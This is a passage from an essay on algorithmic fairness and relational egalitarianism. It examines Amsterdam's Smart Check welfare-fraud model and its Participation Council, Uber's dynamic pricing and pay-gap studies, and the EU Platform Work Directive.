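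A distributive theorist could answer that Mandy does lack a good, a secure tenancy, and that the city could give her one. This would solve much of the problem in her case, because a court can enforce a lease. It is less clear that every kind of standing can be distributed this way, especially when an institution treats someone as a suspect. Kasirzadeh's original story does include unequal power, since the company that helped price Mandy out of her home also influences whether she gets a loan. But the loan in the story is also harmful, so a reader who thinks it unjust may be reacting only to the debt.

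## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the people it checked

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and selected which ones officials should investigate. The model mainly distributed a burden, since an investigation can mean handing over bank records or letting an official into one's home. The city wanted people who had done nothing wrong to bear that burden equally, whatever group they belonged to. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, for which the city gave unusually full access. A council representing benefit recipients raised objections to the project that equal error rates would not have resolved. The case therefore helps show whether anything is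 still wrong when officials spread suspicion evenly.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming childcare benefit. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. The algorithm was only one of the causes, as Amnesty International (2023) acknowledges. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal article on protection against risk profiling, reports that staff knew a claim had a high score but not why. Some told the consultancy PwC that they may have looked extra hard for evidence to confirm the score. The model disproportionately picked out poor households, single parents and people without Dutch nationality. Officials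 also passed the scores to other teams and used them to train other models, and PwC could not reconstruct all the consequences.

### How the model chose whom to check

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, says more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from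 debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city chose a type of model called an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs. It then converts the total, *s*, into a score between 0 and 1:

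score = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose an application starts at −0.2, several addresses add 0.5 and an earlier claim adds 0.1. The total is 0.4, which gives a score of about 0.60. The city's cut-off was 0.56, so the model flags the application. Without the extra addresses, the score would be about 0.48 and the application would pass, so an official can see that the addresses made the difference. But the score would be the same whether the applicant moved around to hide something or because a landlord had evicted them.

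The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in this data. Officials had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices along with their expertise.

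### A bias that changed direction

Lighthouse Reports calculated how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

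Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This is reasonable, but it can hide an inequality. In these figures, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city's measure would have shown no bias, yet a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant.

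The first version was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. A common way to do this is to weight the cases so that both groups appear to need investigation equally often. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50. The cases that needed no investigation get the opposite adjustment. The model is then less likely to associate a non-Western background with needing investigation. This makes the data more accurate if the original difference came from prejudiced investigators, but less accurate if the difference was real.

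In tests on earlier applications, the correction almost equalised the share of wrongful flags among Western and non-Western applicants, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city then piloted the model on live applications between April and August 2023. Çapkurt, drawing on the city's evaluation, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

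Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low, since the training data contained far more problem cases than real life. That would explain why the model flagged so many people, but not why the bias reversed. Chance may explain some of the reversal, because the 408 flagged applications included only a small number from each group.

The accounts disagree about how well the model performed. The City of Amsterdam says the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The disagreement is hard to settle because the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports notes that this left the city with no current human results for comparison.

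In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have considered how much was acceptable. The objection is strong because the city went back to using caseworkers, and its own analysis showed that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called stopping it "a bit like no decision". If all that mattered were spreading wrongful investigations evenly, the city would have needed to show that its caseworkers did this better than the model.

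### The council's objection and the city's answer

The Participation Council wanted neither the model nor the caseworkers to treat applicants with suspicion, so it did not need to compare the two. It had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The city presented Smart Check to them in late 2021, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop, for three reasons. They thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And they worried that the city was using algorithms on its residents without openness or democratic control.

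A rough calculation supports the second reason. At a fraud rate of 3%, about 47 of the pilot's 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had caught all of them, roughly 360 of the 408 people it flagged would not have committed fraud. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so many of those flags could still have been useful, but an applicant who has made a mistake may need help with a form more than an investigation.

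The developers removed age and some other inputs after hearing from the council, and went ahead. Their answer, given in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry (the city's public description of the model), was that officials already investigated people, sometimes for no good reason, and that a more accurate model would spare more of them. The model only gave advice. One employee checked each flag, another carried out any investigation and a third decided on the benefit. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system.

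This was a good answer to the worry about needless checks only if the model worked, and the journalists' findings suggest it didn't. The pilot's failure doesn't prove the council right, because De Koning wanted another year to improve the model and a later version might have been accurate. The council's objection about fundamental rights would have applied to that version too. When journalists asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always maintained that the existing system discriminated.

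The remark about emotion is a weaker answer. People who have lived under a system for years may have strong feelings about it because they know how it works. The city nevertheless counts the consultation as a success, and its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* mentions the council's "valuable input" on the model's design and use. The council could influence which inputs the model used, but not whether there would be a model. The city abolished the council in 2024. Benefit recipients, other users of the city's work and income services, or organisations representing them fill at least six of up to twelve seats on its successor, under the City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

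### If suspicion fell on everyone equally

Until 2007, Amsterdam treated welfare applicants with nearly equal suspicion by sending officials to visit every one of them at home. No group received more visits than another, but every applicant had to let an official inspect their private life before getting help. The Dutch nickname for welfare investigators is "toothbrush counters", because an extra toothbrush might belong to an undeclared partner.

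These visits were not obviously worse than Smart Check. They intruded on far more people but singled nobody out. A visit may be more insulting to someone a model has picked, much as being the only passenger searched at an airport is more insulting than being searched along with everyone else. Even so, visiting every applicant could be demeaning if the city would take a better-off resident's word about a claim of similar value. Smart Check's fairness tests could not detect that difference in treatment, because they compared applicants only with one another.

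In a letter about government algorithms two years before the pilot, the Dutch trade union federation FNV (2021) similarly wrote that prejudiced treatment of citizens is unacceptable even when nobody wrongly loses a benefit. The philosopher Christian Schemmel has a theory that explains how this could be true. Schemmel separates two complaints that relational egalitarians make about distributive theories. The first is that these theories ignore how an institution brought about a shortage. Schemmel thinks this complaint is limited, and a distributive theorist can indeed give extra weight to harms that an institution causes. Schemmel endorses the second complaint, that institutions express attitudes such as contempt or neglect in how they treat people, and that these attitudes can create unjust hierarchies regardless of what people receive.

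Two welfare offices could wrongly investigate the same number of people from each group and still treat them differently. One tells applicants why it is checking them, pays them in the meantime and apologises when it finds nothing. The other gives no reasons, makes them prove their innocence and says nothing when it closes the file. On Schemmel's account, compensating the second office's applicants for their extra hardship would not make the two offices equivalent, because the second would still be treating its applicants as likely cheats.

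Schemmel argues that an institution's attitude is more than the sum of its employees' attitudes. Every clerk in the second office might be kind and dislike the rules, but the office's attitude would still lie in its rules about who must prove what and in how it responds to its mistakes. By this standard, Amsterdam's record was mixed. The city published its model, tested it for bias and stopped it when the results were bad. But when the people it planned to score asked it to drop the project, it treated their objections as advice on how to improve the project.

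Kong argues that distributive equality cannot explain why it is wrong to demean people. The argument rests on a distinction between *allocative* harm, which means losing something such as money or an opportunity, and *representational* harm, which means that a system stereotypes a group or leaves it out. Spreading a stereotype more evenly would not remove the insult. If a city sent every applicant the same letter implying that people on welfare are dishonest, it would still demean them all.

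Kong's idea of structural injustice fits the general practice of suspicion better than a single score. Kong cites Anderson's example of someone who is discriminated against once for having green eyes. That is unfair but not structural, because no lasting system of laws, norms and habits ranks people by eye colour. A wrongful flag for having several addresses might be a similar one-off. Decades of treating welfare applicants as potential cheats come much closer to Kong's idea. It is less certain that Smart Check made this worse. Caseworkers saw the flags but the public did not, so the flags could hardly have spread a public stereotype. Announcing an algorithm to catch welfare fraud might have done so, but nobody measured this.

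In *Algorithmic Injustices*, Birhane and Cummins (2019) propose that developers begin with the people a system affects most, and understand a pattern before trying to predict it. They also argue that sorting people into categories helps create a social order, since somebody has to decide what counts as "successful" or "criminal". In Amsterdam, somebody had to decide what made an application "investigation worthy". That label covered both fraud and serious mistakes, so the same investigators were assigned to both.

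If the city had started with the problems benefit recipients faced, it might have built something else. Van der Vliet and other advocates said the real problems were rising living costs, constantly having to document changes, and officials' distrust. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the model, wondered why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A model for that purpose could use much of the same information, but the city would offer help to the people it flagged.

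Other benefit recipients have shared the council's distrust. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which benefit recipients rejected AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal barely changed their minds. But the people most affected, with whom Birhane and Cummins's principle starts, can want different things. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. Some of them might have preferred an imperfect model to a caseworker they knew to be hostile, and a council of 15 could not speak for all of them. Starting with those most affected is a good way to learn what a system does to people, but it doesn't settle whose preference to follow when they disagree.

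### Software without attitudes

Some philosophers think the trouble lies in the software itself. Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, builds on Rawls's idea of free and equal citizens. Treating people as free means regarding them as able to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. It also means accepting them as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", people whose claims count without their having to earn a hearing first. Schultz argues that algorithms cannot regard anyone this way because they have no minds. They also work by predicting what people will do, which Schultz considers incompatible with treating people as free.

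Smart Check does lack a mind, but so does an application form, and so does a law that guarantees everyone a hearing. If every part of a procedure had to think of people as free, no written rule could be fair. Schemmel's account offers a better approach, which is to examine the institution that writes the rules and acts on the scores. Officials who do have minds can also fail to respect people. In 1984 a welfare employee secretly recorded a male friend's visits to Albine Grumböck, the employee's neighbour and a divorced mother of three who lived on benefits. The office cut off her payments, and she had to go to court to win them back.

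Prediction is also compatible with respect. We can predict that a friend will keep a promise without denying that the friend is free to break it. A prediction becomes disrespectful when someone acts on it instead of listening to the person it concerns. Schultz partly accepts this, allowing that a human decision-maker with independent reasons might meet the standard, but one who merely repeats the algorithm's output would not. Smart Check offered some protection, because employees worked through a checklist of six questions before deciding whether a flagged application needed more investigation. However, Çapkurt finds it unclear whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had picked them. An applicant who doesn't know that their addresses raised the score has no reason to explain them. The city could have given applicants this information even though the software has no mind.

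Smart Check influenced whom officials suspected, but it did not itself distrust anyone. Describing it as if it did could help the responsible officials avoid blame. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that such a system would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

### Can a city share out respect?

A distributive theorist can accept everything said about treatment and reply that respect is one more good to distribute. Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods a just society distributes. The City of Amsterdam promised its elected council a yearly indicator of whether welfare recipients feel that officials treat them with respect. The city could use it to find out whether some groups feel less respected than others, and then give staff more training or more time with each applicant.

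Young rejected this way of thinking in 1990, arguing that it turns relations into things. A right is a rule about what people may do to one another, and people don't hold larger or smaller amounts of it. Power is also a relation. In Young's example, a judge has power over a prisoner only because guards, record-keepers, parole officers and many others do their part. Someone who recorded only how much power the judge had would miss the arrangement that produced it.

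Applicants in the Amsterdam pilot could refuse to let Smart Check process their data, but Çapkurt reports that nobody did. They may have trusted the model, overlooked the notice on the form, or feared that refusing would look suspicious to the office whose money they needed. If they were afraid to refuse, everyone still held the same right, so a list of who held which rights would not have revealed the problem. The respect indicator has a similar weakness, because its figures could improve if recipients came to expect less.

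Distributing rights can still be worthwhile if Young's argument is right. Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, a Dutch welfare recipient, who wants citizens to be able to see every file, report and note that a municipality keeps on them. A law could give everyone that right, and if people could use it safely, it would change how they stand towards officials. Young and a distributive theorist could both support this law and disagree only about whether to call the result a changed relation or a fairer share of power. But Young's description makes it harder to treat having the right on paper as enough.

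Respect also differs from the goods that distributive theories handle best, because it need not be scarce. An official can respect one applicant without having less respect for the next, although time to listen is limited. Esteem is more competitive. Lisa Herzog worries in *If everything is measured, can we still see one another as equals?*, published on Justice Everywhere, that scores from different parts of life could combine into a single rank. Someone who does badly at one thing would then have less chance to earn esteem for another. The childcare scandal came closer to this than Smart Check did, because officials reused parents' risk scores well beyond the check that produced them.

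### Who decides what equal treatment requires

These arguments assume that people ought to stand as equals, and not everyone agrees on what that requires. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), an article in *Bioethics*, bases an objection on this disagreement. Calling an algorithm biased usually means demanding that somebody repair it, compensate people or restrict its use. The article argues that such demands, especially in politics and public policy, need a justification that people with different reasonable views could accept. It argues that the leading accounts of bias fail this test because they presuppose both an egalitarian theory of justice and the view that any action which contributes to an unjust situation is itself wrong.

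The second criticism is fair, because a check that adds slightly to the stigma of welfare may still be justified if it keeps people out of serious debt. The first has less force against the Participation Council. A libertarian could share the council's worries about privacy and excessive use of personal data without believing in any demanding kind of equality. The city also had the power to enter people's homes, so it had at least as much to justify as its critics did. Public justification rests on a contested foundation too, since its defenders commonly base it on respect for citizens as free and equal, which is close to what relational egalitarians want.

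Carter (2025), in *On the Quality of Relational Justice*, suggests another way to narrow the disagreement, by separating a relational view of justice from a relational view of equality. Someone could hold that justice concerns how institutions treat people, and require only that institutions humiliate nobody. That standard is easier to agree on than full equality of status, and the second of the two imaginary welfare offices would still fail it.

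Some disagreement will remain, and Narayanan thinks such questions belong to democratic politics. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues that fairness involves choosing between competing values, and that people should deliberate together to make that choice. This deliberation came late in Amsterdam, where elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council "was being informed" about a project that had been under way for years. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured the political choice of whether to profile people at all. Councillors debated the evaluation early in 2024 and agreed in April to end the project.

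An earlier vote would have given the project more legitimacy, but it might not have protected the people the model scored. Most voters do not live on welfare, so a majority could approve intrusive checks that it never expects to face. Courts can limit such checks. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the rules for SyRI, a national risk-profiling system. According to Çapkurt, one reason was that the government did not tell people how it was using their data, so they could not defend themselves. Amsterdam's voters also control only part of the system, because welfare law is national. A city spokesperson said that this law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish", and that would be true whether a caseworker or a model chose whom to check.

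## Uber drivers whose work is assigned and priced by software

An Uber driver deals with the company's software all day, because it does most of what a dispatcher, a cashier and a supervisor do at an ordinary taxi firm. Smart Check, by contrast, scored an Amsterdam welfare application once, and officials then took over. Researchers have measured what Uber drivers earn and how men's and women's earnings differ. Drivers also complain about how much power the company has over them, which is harder to measure.

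### Between the driver, the passenger and the company

When a passenger requests a ride, the software chooses a driver and offers the job at a stated price, which the driver can accept or decline. Afterwards the passenger rates the driver. Poor ratings can count against a driver, and Uber can deactivate an account, which immediately ends the driver's income from the app.

Uber passengers in the UK used to pay for distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed percentage of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, using the place, the time, the chance that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

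Uber can see the passenger's fare, the driver's pay and a record of which jobs each driver accepts, while the driver sees only the pay. Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Since around the end of 2024, it has shown drivers its average cut for the week, but not its cut on any single trip.

### A pay gap without discrimination

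*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of fairness among Uber drivers, compared men's and women's pay using trip records from more than a million drivers in the United States. Some of the researchers worked, or had worked, for Uber. Women earned about 7% less per hour than men, although the software that assigned trips did not use drivers' gender.

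Cook and colleagues used a standard technique from economics to divide the gap in hourly pay between men and women among its possible causes. For each factor, they multiplied the average difference between men and women by the factor's effect on hourly pay. If men drove two miles an hour faster, for example, and each extra mile an hour raised pay by 1%, speed would account for two percentage points. They found that three factors explained the whole gap. Men drove 2.2% faster, which accounted for half of it. Another third came from experience, because men had completed more trips, and drivers earn more as they learn which jobs to take and where to wait. The rest came from location, because men drove more in places with higher prices and shorter waits. Passengers' cancellations made no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that discrimination played no part.

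In their textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept these calculations but dispute the conclusion. They argue that all three factors can reflect burdens that society places on women. Men had more experience partly because women were much more likely to leave the platform, and the study did not examine whether harassment by passengers drove them away. Women who drive as fast as men may get lower ratings if passengers dislike aggressive driving more in women. Women also tended to live in safer areas and drive near home, while some of the most lucrative areas were less safe.

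The point about experience is the most serious, because the difference in participation between men and women was far larger than the 7% difference in pay. A woman who quits after a frightening ride is no longer counted in a comparison of hourly earnings. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise harassment only as a possibility and do not measure it, and their explanation of the speed difference is also a conjecture. They suggest another reading, in which faster drivers cause more accidents and so provide a worse service, and the software is unfair to women because it does not account for this.

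Both sides could agree on some remedies even if they disagree about what to call the gap. Uber could make harassment easier to report and respond to it more firmly, warn drivers who speed, and teach newcomers what experienced drivers know. Teaching newcomers would narrow the gap even if women kept leaving sooner.

Kong uses the case to argue that a system can reproduce structural injustice without treating anyone differently. The evidence is still distributive, as it was in Mandy's case. An audit of earnings, however broad, could easily miss how ratings affect drivers during the ride. A driver who depends on a passenger's rating has a reason to put up with remarks she would otherwise challenge. She might earn as much as a man on the same trip and still be less free to object to the passenger's remarks.

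### What happened to pay in Britain

In the UK, people have a legal right to obtain the data that a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, used this right to request data on behalf of Uber drivers. Binns and colleagues worked with the non-profit for two years and analysed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They chose what to measure after discussing early results with a group of 15 drivers.

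Uber drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours are counted as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's ruling that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber pays them only from the moment they accept a job until they drop the passenger off. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers in the sample earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

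The researchers then compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after it, adjusting for inflation.

| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal's definition (all time logged in and available) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Uber's definition (from accepting a job to drop-off) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The fall therefore came mostly from longer waits between jobs. Dividing one row by the other suggests that waiting rose from about 40% of drivers' time to about 47%. Drivers blamed a recruitment drive, which would have lengthened waits under any pricing formula. Binns and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. But Uber also partly controls the number of drivers, and an extra driver costs the company very little while waiting.

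Uber's mean cut of the fare stayed at 25%, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips. It also tended to take a larger percentage of higher fares, so the mean cut per trip can understate its share of the total passengers paid. Suppose Uber's cut on five trips is 50%, 29%, 29%, 29% and −12%, where the last driver receives more than the passenger paid. The mean is 25% and the median is 29%. If the first trip cost £40 and the others £10 each, Uber keeps £27.50 of the £80 that passengers paid, or 34%. In the actual data, what Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose from £8.47 in the period from 2020 to early 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Inflation could account for part of that rise.

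Of the 114 drivers whose records covered both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups did not differ clearly in hours worked or years of experience, though those who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

The researchers also argue that pay became harder to predict, but this is their weakest finding. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, using a scale on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, while one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, so failures like this may come more from unstable models than from a change that made drivers' knowledge useless. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024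 pay well, so drivers could probably learn the new patterns.

Uber rejected the findings. A spokesperson quoted by TaxiPoint did not "recognise the figures" and said that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March. That total does not refute the complaint, because it would also rise if more people drove or if they worked longer hours. Uber's claim that its average cut has been stable is stronger, because the mean supports it. The sample is also open to criticism. It covers 258 of roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and all 258 had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for drivers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

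Drivers are also free to choose their hours, a benefit that wage figures leave out. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), the economist Keith Chen and colleagues estimated the lowest pay American Uber drivers would have accepted for each hour they worked, and compared it with what they earned. They concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under less flexible arrangements. The benefit is large, especially for someone who has to fit driving around childcare or another job. However, the data are from before the UK changes, and a driver who has to stay logged in longer to earn the same amount has less of this freedom.

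### The argument from domination

*The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) applies Young's political theory to this kind of software. Young described five "faces" of oppression: exploitation, powerlessness, marginalisation, cultural imperialism (treating the dominant group's experience as the norm) and violence. Exploitation means that one group works under the control of another, for the other group's purposes and benefit, so it involves more than low pay. Naudts finds it among delivery drivers, who can neither examine nor influence the software that manages them, and who push themselves to their limits for fear that it will dismiss them. Powerlessness means lacking the authority or status to help set the rules one works under.

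Naudts also warns against using these words for every disadvantage. On Young's account, only social groups suffer oppression, and people are not a social group merely because an algorithm groups them together. Whether British Uber drivers are one is debatable. They share an occupation and many are immigrants, but some drive full-time for years while others drive a few evenings a month.

Domination is the easier charge to apply because it doesn't require such a group. It means being subject to someone's power without effective control over how they use it, even if they never use it to do harm. In this respect, the 21 drivers who earned more after dynamic pricing were no better off than the 93 who earned less. Uber replaced the formula that determined their income without giving any of them a vote. One driver told Binns and colleagues that everyone had agreed to the change "because we do not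 have any other option".

The change also affected drivers' relationship with passengers. When drivers received a fixed percentage of the fare, Uber could not charge a passenger more without paying the driver more, so drivers had little reason to object to high fares. Once Uber set fares and driver pay separately, a driver picking someone up from the airport could no longer tell whether they were both getting a reasonable deal or Uber was keeping half the fare. Some drivers began asking passengers what they had paid, which felt awkward, until Uber banned the question.

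A sceptic can object that most sellers have no say over prices. A wheat farmer cannot influence the world price of wheat, and nobody says the market dominates farmers. An Uber driver can decline a job, log off or work for a competitor, and many employees with a fixed shift and a human manager would envy that.

Uber sets the price of each trip and can observe what each driver accepts, whereas no one sets the world price of wheat or knows what a particular farmer would settle for. In a 2024 call with investors, Uber's chief executive described targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and "behavioral patterns", with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could mean sending drivers the trips they like, or offering less to a driver who has shown that she will accept poor jobs when her rent is due. The British study does not establish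 that Uber offers such drivers less, but on the relational view it matters that Uber could, and that the driver would have no way of finding out.

The uncertainty affects drivers even if their suspicions are wrong. Some drivers told researchers they thought the software sent them fewer jobs if they declined any. One described turning down two, hearing nothing for a while and deciding to accept the next "whether it suits me or not". If the software does not penalise refusals, this driver gave up the freedom to decline an unsuitable job because of a mistaken belief that only Uber could have corrected.

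Drivers' freedom to leave reduces Uber's power over them, but more for some than for others. A student who drives at weekends can stop tomorrow, while someone who took out a car loan to do the work cannot leave so easily, and a competitor may use the same kind of pricing. Domination is therefore a matter of degree here, and it is probably greatest for the drivers who depend most on the app.

### If no person ranks above you

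One argument for the opposite conclusion is that software could free drivers from having a superior at all. Müller (2023) builds this argument on the work of the philosopher Niko Kolodny in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, then rejects it. Kolodny argues that being ruled, even by someone who rules well, is troubling because it places us below other people, with whom we have a claim to stand as equals. This "subordination complaint" applies only to our relations with other people. A storm that ruins a picnic doesn't make anyone its inferior. If an algorithm makes the decisions instead of a person, it seems that nobody is left to be our superior and the complaint disappears.

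Kolodny writes about political authority, but Müller extends the argument to decisions such as whether to end someone's employment. The argument is somewhat persuasive for taxi drivers. A dispatcher at a minicab office can send friends to the airport and leave a driver who complained waiting until last. Drivers may have to flatter him, laugh at his jokes and cover his shifts. Software that assigns jobs by distance does not favour friends or reward flattery, so it improves the standing as well as the income of a driver who has worked under a bad dispatcher.

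Müller replies that the people who deploy the software still have the power. Fixed rules can make their use of it more predictable and less discriminatory, but do not take it away from whoever chooses the rules. This seems right about Uber. Software has replaced the dispatcher, but people at the company decided to introduce dynamic pricing, and they could reverse that decision next month.

However, the reply doesn't defeat the whole argument, because software can either limit a company's power or extend it. The old formula limited Uber's power, since anyone with a map and a clock could roughly check a fare, and while the formula was in force, no manager could quietly pay one driver less than another for the same trip. Dynamic pricing uses more sophisticated software, but it removed that limit and left the company freer to treat each trip, and possibly each driver, differently. Whether automation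 has weakened a driver's superiors therefore depends on whether the rules bind the people who own the software.

If the drivers owned the platform as a cooperative and voted on the formula, the same program could send the same driver to the same street corner for the same money. A driver might be outvoted, but no outside owner would control her work. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, similarly locates the injustice in the economic power around algorithms and argues that adjusting the algorithms leaves it in place. That is too sweeping as a general rule, since returning to a fixed percentage would adjust the algorithm and give Uber less discretion. But the cooperative example does suggest that it is a mistake to describe the software as the boss, because although it greatly affects what drivers do, the power behind it belongs to whoever can change it.

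Removing the human supervisor also disadvantages drivers. A decent dispatcher can make allowances when a drunk passenger gives one star out of spite, or when a driver refuses three jobs because her child is ill. Matching software, like Kentucky's table of points, can allow for an excuse only if somebody has provided for it. When a driver challenged Uber about its share of a fare, the company replied that he had seen the price and accepted it.

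### What the European directive requires

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). In October 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which sets rules for the companies behind those apps. The directive gave governments until 2 December 2026 to change their national laws to comply.

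Part of the EU's directive on gig work concerns *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign work or make decisions about workers. According to the European Commission's summary in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers gain a right to information about the automated systems used to manage them. They can have a human review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive also provides for platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing them.

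Another part of the directive concerns who counts as an employee. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. *Zero for 27* (2026), a post about the delays on the blog Thoughts of European, describes this as the directive's centrepiece.

The presumption of employment has the clearest effect on what workers receive. Employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage, sick pay and injury insurance, which many people who work through apps don't get. The rules on algorithmic management do not allocate money. A platform could explain its system and review every suspension without changing what it pays. The driver's position would still change, because the company would owe her an explanation and a hearing. In that sense these duties are relational, though they may also affect pay if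 drivers use what they learn to bargain.

These measures do not go as far as Young would want. A driver who contests a decision can challenge how the company applied a rule to her, but Young's idea of self-determination includes a say in making the rules. Consultation comes closer, but a company can consult people and then do as it planned, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council. A human reviewer can do little except repeat a low score if she cannot see the reasons for it and has no authority to overrule it.

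British experience suggests that the directive needs both of its parts. The UK is outside the EU, but its Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that Uber drivers are workers with a right to the minimum wage. Uber introduced dynamic pricing two years later, and the ruling did not stop it from hiding passengers' fares from drivers. Worker status gave drivers a right to minimum pay but little control over how Uber set their pay.

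Most European drivers have been promised all of this but do not yet have it. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote on 1 December 2026 that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, and that about half of the other 24 member states were debating bills. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, put the final number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the subject tags on Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Unions also warned that some of the remaining countries planned to weaken existing labour laws.

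Germany was among those that had fallen behind. Its upper house, the Bundesrat, had called on the government to produce a bill before the deadline, and suggested banning subcontracting by requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support such a ban in *Employees without Employers*. A presumption of employment may not solve the problem in their title, because a courier can have a contract, a payslip and a legal employer and still spend the day taking instructions from another company's software.

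## Who answers when software takes part in hiring

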